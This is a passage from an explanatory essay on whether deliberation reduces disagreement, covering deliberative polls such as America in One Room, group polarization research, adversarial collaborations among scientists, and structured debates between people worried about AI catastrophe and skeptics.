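In September 2019, just before the presidential primaries, 526 registered voters from around the United States met in Dallas for an event called America in One Room. All but three stayed to the end, and a control group of 844 answered the same questions at home. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports how opinions changed on 47 proposals about immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

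The researchers classified 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each, at least 15 percent of each party had chosen the far end of the scale, with the two parties at opposite ends, and most of the remaining members of each party who had an opinion leaned toward their own party's end. The table shows the average ratings for some of these proposals before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
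|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the country illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
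| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal of investment in infrastructure and renewable energy | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 more polarized proposals. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as statistically significant. One of the 19 is the trade agreement, which both parties ended up favoring, although the gap between them did not shrink significantly. The control group hardly changed. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 initially less polarized proposals, so deliberation mostly narrowed the widest gaps.

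However, the parties rarely moved toward each other. On 19 of the 26 proposals, their average opinions moved in the same direction, though some of these shifts were tiny. For example, both parties became less supportive of cutting refugee numbers and of the savings bonds. The gaps shrank because the party that started further from where opinion was heading usually moved more. This parallel but unequal updating may be how a shared set of arguments can produce convergence.

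Fishkin and colleagues suggest that partisans had formed their opinions by hearing mostly one side. If so, each party arrived having missed different arguments, and the party that had missed the most persuasive ones changed its views over the weekend. Democrats worried that the more ambitious economic proposals would add to the national debt, and participants from different regions pointed out that a single national minimum wage ignores local conditions. Many participants had relatives or acquaintances who were in the country illegally, and the groups talked about them. The discussions therefore included some perspective-getting, which may help explain why Republicans moved so far on immigration.

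People with the most extreme opinions moved too. Republicans who had given the proposal to admit fewer refugees a 10 rated it 6.49 on average after the weekend, and Democrats who had given the savings bonds a 10 rated them 4.56. These people started at the end of the scale, so they could hardly have become more extreme, and some would have given a milder answer on another day without any discussion. The control group helps rule out that explanation, because the most extreme partisans moved significantly closer together on all 26 proposals compared with similar people in that group. A popular account, Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, gives the impression that this result applied to participants in general, but among all party members it held for 20 of the 26.

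Hostility also fell. On the feeling thermometer, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from about 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Both gains were larger than the 9 degrees Santoro and Broockman found after a video call. People's feelings toward their own party hardly changed. Those who had given the most extreme answers warmed the most. The ten Republicans who had chosen the end of the scale on at least 16 of the 26 proposals raised their average rating of Democrats from 5 to 29, though ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

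Fishkin and colleagues attribute the warmth to Allport's conditions for contact, which the event was designed to meet. Participants had equal status, institutional support and the common task of choosing questions for the experts. This explanation is plausible, but in Lowe's review those conditions did not seem to matter. The warmth may have come as much from three days of meals and conversation with people who turned out to be pleasant.

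### What was left a year later

The new opinions did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). By July 2020, ten months after the event, participants' scores had moved much of the way back to their starting point. Some change remained, but it seemed to disappear when the researchers compared it with changes in the control group.

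Fishkin and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter whether the effects last if the purpose is to consult the public. A deliberative poll is meant to show what people think just after studying a question, and policymakers can treat the result as a recommendation even if participants later forget the arguments. This is a fair defense of the method as a kind of opinion poll, but it means accepting that a single weekend doesn't permanently narrow a disagreement, especially when people go home to a bitter election campaign.

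Some changes in opinion may last longer than others. At a later event on reforming American elections, Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30 to 48 percent over the weekend. Three months later it was 38 percent, so a little under half of the gain remained. This was one of the changes the organizers chose to report because they were still significant, so it probably lasted better than most.

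In an October 2020 follow-up, participants in America in One Room favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, while the control group favored him by 3.8. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a civic awakening. Ten months after the weekend, participants were more likely than the control group to think their political opinions were worth listening to and to know which party controlled each house of Congress. They were also following the campaign more closely.

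The weekend's effect was probably smaller than the 28-point lead suggests. If the weekend caused the whole difference between the two groups, roughly 12 in every 100 voters must have switched from Trump to Biden because of it. But Fishkin and colleagues estimate that, by changing people's policy opinions, the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by only about 2 percentage points, or 6 points among people with middling scores.

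They also used the control group to build a statistical model that predicted votes from people's characteristics and opinions before the event, including their opinions of both candidates. It predicted most participants' votes accurately and underestimated support for Biden mainly among people with middling scores. This suggests that the weekend affected some people in the middle, but that part of the gap may have been there from the start. Fishkin and colleagues show that people leaving the study didn't cause the gap, since differences in background between the two groups stayed much the same over time, but those stable differences could still affect the comparison.

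Even if the effect on votes was real, participants moved as a group toward one candidate rather than converging. Their policy scores had also moved left in four of the five areas, and right only on the economy. Fishkin and colleagues argue that the parties' positions could easily be reversed in a different election, but Republican strategists would probably want evidence of this before recommending the method.

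### What happens when like-minded people deliberate

The legal scholar Sunstein (2000) was among those who warned that deliberation could make disagreement worse, citing group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking together. For example, a parents' group that leans toward gun control is likely to favor it more strongly after a meeting.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) describe an experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. After talking among themselves, the liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. In the working-paper version, they report that the division between the two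 cities grew significantly.

Members of each group also came to agree more with each other. An observer at a meeting in either Boulder or Colorado Springs would have seen people coming together. Someone would have had to compare the two cities to see the harm, a wider divide between them.

Two mechanisms could produce this result. One is a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose six neighbors all lean toward building a bypass around their town. Each knows three reasons for it that the others haven't thought of, and all six know the same objection, that the road would cross a wood. After an hour's discussion, each knows 18 reasons for the bypass and still only one against. Each neighbor can reasonably become more confident given these arguments, but the arguments are a poor sample because nobody who opposes the road was there.

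The other mechanism is social comparison, in which people adjust their opinions after learning what others think. One of the neighbors may think she is the bypass's most enthusiastic supporter, then discover that she is about average for the group. To stand out again, she has to become keener. Others may keep quiet about the wood because nobody else seems bothered by it.

Social pressure during the meeting doesn't seem to fully explain why opinions shift. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) found in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even people's anonymous statements of their own opinions became more extreme and more alike. Participants may still have wanted to see themselves as loyal to their group, but they weren't just saying what the others wanted to hear.

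The experiment was small, and its groups never met each other. It shows what happens when people talk only with their own side, but it isn't evidence that talking with the other side pushes people apart. The paper's title refers to Deliberation Day, a national holiday proposed by Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin on which citizens would discuss the issues in small groups during a presidential campaign. If people met only with their neighbors, many groups would resemble those in Boulder and Colorado Springs. To avoid this, the organizers would have to mix people from different places, which is expensive to do in person.

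### Do deliberative polls push people to extremes?

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for group polarization in 21 deliberative polls, most of them in the United States and Britain. The polls involved 5,736 people in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gave the researchers 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue.

For each case they checked whether the group's average opinion had moved away from the midpoint of the scale, toward the end it was already nearer. If discussion mainly worked through the pressures Sunstein described, this should have happened well over half the time. It happened in 45 percent of cases, and on average the groups moved slightly toward the midpoint, by 0.022 on a 0-to-1 scale.

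The researchers also checked whether groups drifted toward the opinions of their more privileged members (men, the better educated and the better off). Again, this happened no more than half the time, between 45 and 48 percent, depending on how they defined privilege.

The discussions changed people's minds a good deal, even though the result was near zero. The typical participant's answer changed by about 0.2 on the same scale, or two points out of ten, but participants did not regularly become more extreme.

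The groups didn't regularly come together either. Luskin and colleagues measured how widely opinions were spread within each group, and the spread narrowed in 60 percent of cases. The average narrowing was only 0.013 on the 0-to-1 scale. In their example, the spread would narrow by more than that if two members of a group of 20 each moved a tenth of the scale toward the average and nobody else moved. The convergence in Dallas was between party averages on issues chosen because the parties were far apart. Across many polls and issues, deliberation changes people's opinions without making them much more alike.

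Luskin and colleagues don't consider it a failure when deliberation pushes people apart. They think its aim is to bring people closer to the opinions they would hold if they had unlimited information and time to reflect. For some people that might mean a more extreme opinion, or one further from their neighbor's. Two voters who have never thought about trade may both choose the midpoint of a scale, then find after a weekend's study that they disagree.

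They expected groups to become more extreme about half the time if people were really weighing the arguments. This assumes, without independent evidence, that ordinary life makes opinions too extreme about as often as it makes them too mild. All 21 events also used much the same design, so the data can't show what the same people would have done without moderators or balanced briefings. Fishkin, one of the researchers, has an obvious interest in the result.

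But Sunstein had already accepted in 2000 that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize, which he attributed to the materials they receive. The two sides mostly agree on what happens in each kind of group. They disagree more about which kind is a better guide to real political discussion, and Sunstein has a strong case there, because few people discuss politics in randomly assembled groups with a moderator.

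### Which parts of the design matter?

Deliberative polls differ from the Colorado groups most clearly in their membership. Random assignment puts people with opposing views in the same group, so the pool of arguments is less one-sided. The briefing adds arguments the group may not have thought of, and the moderator makes sure the group discusses them. Experts with different views then answer questions. In Dallas, more than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group.

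Deliberative polls also reduce social comparison by not making anyone declare a final position. There is no show of hands, and the last questionnaire is confidential. The Colorado results suggest that confidentiality can't do much by itself, because opinions there became more extreme even when people gave them anonymously. The mixed membership and balanced arguments are probably more important.

This is still partly a guess, because the control group in Dallas received nothing. The experiment shows the effect of the whole weekend, but can't separate the briefing from the discussions, the experts or three days of living with strangers. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that discussion is essential, because people who were given only the information in earlier deliberative polls changed their opinions little or not at all.

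They also argue that partisans who only receive information are likely to become more entrenched, citing the original study of the backfire effect. This argument is weaker, since the effect rarely appears in larger experiments, and Guess and Coppock's participants changed their minds somewhat without any discussion. A long briefing on five policy areas may have less effect on its own because people don't finish it, whereas someone who expects to discuss the minimum wage in the morning has a reason to read about it the night before.

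If discussion does matter, researchers also need to know whether group members influence one another. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization* (2019), which analyzes small groups in a field experiment, explains why organizers should assign people to groups at random. When people choose their own groups, friends who already agree tend to sit together, and their similar answers afterwards can look like persuasion.

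The quality of the arguments people hear probably matters as well. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links it to changes of opinion after deliberation. Participants seem to take up well-reasoned arguments selectively, which can rearrange opinions in ways that the usual measures of polarization miss. For instance, if equal numbers of people switch sides in each direction, the average stays the same even though many people have changed their minds.

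Discussion in mixed groups doesn't always moderate people's views. Fishkin and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Wojcieszak in which people with extreme views became more extreme after deliberating. The team had expected better results in Dallas because participants had to justify their opinions to others, which tends to make people care more about being right. This explanation may be correct, but the event couldn't test it because there was no comparison group that discussed the issues without having to give reasons.

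There is somewhat more evidence that the method can work across old and bitter divisions. After a deliberative poll in Northern Ireland, Protestants and Catholics each saw the other community as more trustworthy and more open to reason. Researchers also used deliberative polls to study opinions on policies affecting the Roma in Bulgaria and Aboriginal people in Australia.

### Who comes, and does anything follow?

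People who agree to spend a long weekend discussing politics with strangers may be unusually open-minded. Organizers of deliberative polls pay participants partly to attract those who wouldn't come for the discussion alone. Fishkin and colleagues found that, before the event, participants and the control group gave almost the same answers about whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons or were thinking clearly. The two groups also did about equally well on five of seven general political knowledge questions.

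This is only partly reassuring, because everyone in both groups belonged to a survey panel and had agreed to answer long questionnaires about politics. We can learn little from the comparison about people who refuse surveys, who may include some of the angriest partisans. But the people in Dallas with the most extreme positions warmed most to the other side, so extreme opinions don't seem to prevent the method from working once people turn up.

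Even a successful event changes few people directly. More than 500 people came to Dallas, but the millions of voters they were meant to represent heard none of the discussions. Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that reducing polarization in the country would require many people outside the sample to change. Luskin and colleagues say that many deliberative polls have affected later decisions by governments or other bodies, but a poll doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Legislators who answer to their party's most committed voters have little reason to adopt the participants' opinions, because those voters didn't take part in the discussions.

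Holding the discussions online removes the cost of flights and hotels, and can put someone from Boulder in a group with someone from Colorado Springs. Stanford's platform, which uses an automated moderator, had been used in Japan, Hong Kong, Chile, Canada and the United States by 2024, with up to 1,000 people in 104 small groups at once. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an online moderator assisted by AI can produce some of the same effects as meetings in person. Even if it can, online participants won't have the meals and corridor conversations that may account for some of the warmth in Dallas.

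A language model can also take a larger part, writing a position for the group. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere had people in Britain write down their opinions on social and political questions. A model drafted statements meant to win a small group's support, then revised them after members criticized them. The research involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their opinions tended to converge afterwards. The researchers replicated the main findings with a representative British sample.

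A preference of 56 percent is a modest advantage, since 50 percent would mean that people liked both equally. The statement also serves a different purpose from a deliberative poll, which doesn't ask for a joint position because doing so could pressure people to agree. Two people can endorse the same paragraph because it is fair to both of them, or because it is vague about what they disagree on. The participants didn't talk to each other directly either, so the procedure offers little of the contact that seems to reduce hostility.

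Organizers have also used deliberation to ask the public about AI. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for an online forum on how generative AI chatbots should behave toward their users. Most people hadn't had long to form opinions on this question, let alone divide into hostile camps, so the forum was closer to an exercise in forming opinions than to the meeting of committed opponents in Dallas.

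## Do scientists change their minds when they test a dispute together?

A few scientists on opposite sides of a dispute have tried to settle it through adversarial collaboration, in which they decide together, in advance, what would count for or against each view. They usually end up agreeing about the data but not about what the data mean, and almost nobody abandons a theory. Unlike most participants in a deliberative poll, scientists in a dispute have often studied it for years, and some have built a career on one answer.

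### Agreeing on the test first

In an ordinary scientific quarrel, one researcher publishes a critique, the other publishes a reply, and each runs experiments that the other considers unfair. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman complained in 2003 that such disputes were needlessly acrimonious, as American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) recounts. He had already tried an alternative with a critic, Ralph Hertwig, and a neutral colleague, Barbara Mellers. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, recommend a procedure that goes roughly as follows:

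1. Instead of writing a critique, one side proposes joint research. If the differences are deep, the two sides ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter, who settles disagreements and collects the data.
2. The rivals design a study together. Each side says which results would change its mind, at least somewhat, and how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes the answers down.
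3. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study won't settle the matter, and each side may propose one more experiment.
4. The rivals publish together, with separate discussions where they still disagree. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other.

The written predictions matter because researchers are good at explaining away results they dislike and may sincerely misremember what they expected. The extra experiments let each side test its explanation rather than just assert it.

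Mellers and her co-authors presented the method as new. A few months later, an *Erratum* (2001) in the same journal acknowledged that Edwin Locke had already worked in a similar way with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, two scientists who disagreed.

### Is Linda a bank teller?

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had told people about a woman named Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and concerned with social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky called the mistake a conjunction effect, and argued that people were judging how closely Linda resembled their idea of each type.

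In one version, different groups estimated how many women like Linda fitted different descriptions. Hertwig questioned the evidence from this version, arguing that some readers took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either category, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He predicted that the effect would disappear with the clearer but clumsy wording "bank tellers and are feminists", while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Both expected it to disappear with "bank tellers who are feminists".

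The table shows the average estimates of how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description in the three experiments the researchers designed together. A conjunction effect occurs when people give a higher number for a combined description than for bank tellers alone.

| Description | Judged alongside one other occupation | Judged alone | Judged and ranked alongside five others |
|---|---|---|---|
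| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers *and* feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers *and are* feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers *who are* feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

In the first experiment, the effect appeared with all three wordings, so both men's predictions about the "who are" wording were wrong. Hertwig then proposed an experiment that removed the other occupation, and Kahneman proposed one that added more occupations. Each experiment matched its proposer's prediction and supported his side.

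Hertwig and Kahneman wrote that they still disagreed at the end. Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the effect. Kahneman considered the first and last experiments to have conclusively ruled out the ambiguity explanation, but admitted that the middle one had come as a complete surprise. He suggested that people think more analytically when they judge a description alone, and proposed ways to test this. Both also learned that the result depended on whether people were comparing several descriptions, which neither had predicted.

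Twenty years later, Chandrashekar and colleagues came closer to settling the original question in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), which repeated the study with 1,032 people. They found the effect for Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation, and these results favor Kahneman. But they found no effect for a second character, James, and FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, records the overall outcome as mixed.

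### Two theories of consciousness

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an adversarial collaboration by the Cogitate Consortium on how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with a burst of activity in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the network responsible is probably toward the back of the brain.

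"ARC-COGITATE," the consortium's own history of the project, dates the first meeting to March 2018. Stanislas Dehaene represented the workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch represented integrated information theory. They helped develop the predictions, which the group registered along with the criteria for passing or failing. To limit bias, researchers without a stake in either theory were to collect and analyze the data, although the consortium also lists Boly as leading one of the recording sites.

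The researchers showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, while recording their brain activity with scanners or with electrodes inside the skull. The table summarizes the main results.

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| From which part of the brain can researchers tell what someone is seeing? | Predicted the front. They could tell faces from objects there, but mostly not which way a face was turned. | Predicted the back, with no gain from adding the front. Confirmed. |
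| What happens while the picture is on the screen? | Predicted a burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it disappears. Only the burst at the start occurred. | Predicted activity at the back for as long as the picture lasts. Confirmed at a small share of electrodes, but information about which way a face was turned faded early. |
| Which areas synchronize? | Predicted brief links between the front and the areas that recognize faces and objects. The registered measure found none, but another measure did. | Predicted lasting links among areas at the back. The links were brief. |

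Neither theory passed. The missing burst was a serious problem for the workspace theory because none of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern, while some elsewhere did. The lack of lasting connections was just as serious for integrated information theory, in which connections are supposed to determine what a person experiences.

Neither side gave up its theory. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen this, because the experiment tested claims about where and when things happen in the brain, not the mathematical or computational core of either theory. A theorist can revise the claims about location and keep the core. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to give a verdict, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data.

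Koch did concede a related bet, made with the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998, that researchers would discover how the brain produces consciousness within 25 years. Nautilus links his concession to the collaboration's results. The bet had a deadline and concerned the whole field's progress, so he could lose it without abandoning integrated information theory.

The collaboration did not end the hostility between the theories' supporters. In September 2023, after press coverage of the first results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. But people on both sides are still willing to work together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for similar tests in monkeys and mice. Koch and Tononi are co-authors, as are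 proponents of the workspace theory.

### Are conservatives more rigid than liberals?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, whether the two are equally rigid, or whether people at both extremes are more rigid than moderates. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published work supporting each position.

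They began by listing 44 ways in which researchers had measured rigidity, then rejected every measure that any of them considered flawed or biased. The only one left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. Agreeing on a measure was useful because studies using different ones could have gone on contradicting each other indefinitely. They also ran a pretest with 2,012 people to find universities that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally, and pairs of claims, one flattering each side. One pair was that Republicans are more intolerant of other ethnic groups and that Democrats are more intolerant of opposing political views.

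In two preregistered studies with a total of 6,181 Americans, participants rated the accuracy of several claims from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them and rated them again. Between 54 and 68 percent of people, depending on the claim and the study, moved toward the evidence. Conservatives moved by 17.7 points on average and liberals by 20.4 in one study, and by 12.8 and 14.7 in the other. Across both studies, people one standard deviation more conservative than average moved about one point less, and people with more extreme views moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less.

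Depending on the claim, 11 to 25 percent of people rated it as less accurate after reading evidence for it. This isn't necessarily a backfire effect, because the studies had no control group.

The rivals agreed on the size and direction of the effects but didn't all draw the same conclusion. Those who expected more rigidity on the right could point to a small difference that appeared in both studies, while those who expected the two sides to be alike could point out that it was close to zero. The researchers had deliberately not fixed in advance how large a difference would matter, so their agreement didn't oblige anyone to concede. They accepted that rival scholars could reasonably interpret the same numbers differently, and concluded that researchers, including themselves, might need to revise their beliefs about the link between ideology and rigidity.

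### A language model as go-between

Mellers has since tried the method with AI. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) concerns a dispute between two groups of researchers over how people judge the share of minority faces in a display. People tend to overestimate it, and the groups disagreed about whether viewers do so more when the minority in the display is also a minority in their own community.

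The researchers used large language models to extract and organize each side's claims, identify the main disagreements and suggest experiments. The human collaborators refined the designs and ran two preregistered experiments, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic makeup of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the faces belonged to a minority in their own community. The two groups' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results.

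This outcome was better than in the other three cases, probably because the dispute was narrower. Both groups could accept that an effect existed without giving up a theory of the mind. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues did not compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the convergence may have had little to do with the AI. They suggest that an AI model can also act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer, which could help rivals who can't find an arbiter they both trust.

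### What the adversaries say afterwards

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated. One participant said that people don't seem to change their minds much, but do become a little more open.

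None of the scientists said that the results had favored the other side. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their opponent had moved closer to them, and five complained that the opponent hadn't moved enough. These answers can't all be right unless people whose theories did badly were less likely to take part. Isch and colleagues say they know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted complete defeat. More generously, one arbiter of several projects suggested that the results tend to show that both sides had exaggerated beforehand, so nobody had good reason to change their mind entirely.

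When asked about conflict with their rivals, the scientists most often said there had been none. Twenty-seven of the 29 said they would collaborate this way again, though nine would want the right circumstances or opponent. Most thought the work was better than their usual research, and none thought it was worse. Several became more skeptical of behavioral science in general because they had seen how easily a researcher can design an experiment to support an argument.

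But this is a favorable sample. Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people, and everyone who replied came from a project that had been published or was close to publication, so researchers who quit in anger are missing. Participants also judged their own changes of mind afterwards, which is the weakness in Lord and colleagues' death-penalty experiment. Clark and Tetlock took part in the study with Bowes, so they are not neutral about the method. Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) argues that the few existing projects show that the method doesn't overcome human biases and often ends in calls for more research.

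That criticism is fair if the purpose is to declare a winner. But the method led Hertwig and Kahneman to state the limits of their claims in print, and the political psychologists to agree on a measure. Isch's participants said it works best when the disagreement is genuine and well defined. This makes it harder to apply to a dispute about the distant future, such as the risk from AI, where no experiment can give the answer in time.

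### Does knowledge bring people together?

Scientists in these disputes know far more about their subject than most people do, but their knowledge doesn't seem to make them agree. *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics* (Drummond and Fischhoff, 2017) reports a similar pattern in the American public, based on beliefs about six scientific topics in the General Social Survey, a nationally representative survey.

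People's beliefs about stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution were related to both their politics and their religion, and their beliefs about climate change were related to their politics. On all four topics, the division was wider among people with more education, more science courses or greater knowledge of basic science. There was little such division over nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Knowledge therefore goes with polarization mainly where political or religious groups have already taken sides. The data are correlational, so they don't show that science courses polarize people.

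One explanation is motivated reasoning. People who know more are better at finding flaws in unwelcome evidence, and may use that skill to defend their group's position. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people read a table of invented results. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers interpreted it more accurately than others. When a similar table was about gun control, they were more accurate mainly if the correct answer suited their politics.

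A rival explanation is that educated people on each side start from different factual beliefs, so they can come to disagree more even when they reason correctly, as Ruth and Omar did with the water study. An economist who has read many studies finding that rent control reduces the supply of housing has good reason to look for a mistake in a study that finds the opposite. Someone who knew nothing about the earlier studies would not have that reason, so the economist's knowledge makes her more resistant to the new study, whatever her politics.

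Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) tried to separate the two explanations in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. In three studies, they controlled for people's prior beliefs about the facts. Political identity still affected how people reasoned, but its effect was no stronger among sophisticated people, while prior beliefs tended to affect sophisticated people more. This favors the second explanation for why the most knowledgeable people disagree the most. However, statistical adjustment can't fully separate beliefs from identity, because people often get their factual beliefs from their political group.

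The study by Bowes and colleagues fits this account, since most people moved toward evidence from sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally, and people with extreme views moved almost as much as moderates. Outside an experiment, the two sides rarely share sources, and well-informed people have usually read a great deal from one side's sources. Reading more from those sources would probably widen the gap, but both sides would find it harder to dismiss evidence from a study they had helped design.

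## What happened when people worried about AI catastrophe argued with skeptics for weeks?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people worried about AI catastrophe and skeptics to compare their arguments and forecasts, for four months in 2022 and for eight weeks in 2023. Over the eight weeks, the median estimated probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent among the worried group and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among skeptics. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), conclude that neither group moved much toward the other. Many of those who did move gave reasons other than the discussions.

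### The 2022 tournament

The first attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. About half of the 169 participants were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes four stages, in which participants first forecast alone and later discussed the questions in teams. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers wanted to reward accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants therefore had a reason to share their best arguments with the people they disagreed with.

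The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent and 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

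Some readers of these results doubted that the two sides had engaged with each other's arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. One participant noticed that teams commented less as the tournament went on. Another saw no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, a longer discussion about AI alone, with better advocates, should have brought the groups closer together.

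### Eight weeks in 2023

Rosenberg and colleagues designed the follow-up partly to test these criticisms. They invited 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent and had explained their reasoning well. They also wanted 11 people who would put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. To find them, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and knowledgeable generalists.

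The funder's staff helped choose the concerned group, which was a sensible way to find good advocates but makes that group a poor sample of AI experts. The researchers also selected everyone on both sides partly for being collaborative, and angrier or more stubborn people might have changed their minds even less.

The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which world economic output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed most people but allowed a recovery would not count.

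The project ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. Skeptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century, along with other material on the danger from AI. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers could change their minds. The researchers moderated about 35 of these calls. The rest of the discussion was on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when people became combative. Most skeptics also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

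The researchers paid people for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, partly because skeptics had more to read and partly because they chose to spend longer on their forecasts. The extra reading presented only the case for worry, so the project is a better test of whether skeptics change their minds after studying that case than of whether worried people change theirs after studying the case against it.

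### How far each side moved

The table shows the forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Start: median | End: median | Start: mean | End: mean | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the two groups' median forecasts shrank from about 25 points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The skeptics did not move toward concern as a group. Their median rose slightly, but their mean fell. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error.

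Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they were encouraged by how politicians and the public were reacting to AI. The response after OpenAI released GPT-4, just before the project began, was stronger than they had expected. A fourth had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth moved some probability from human extinction to an AI takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason.

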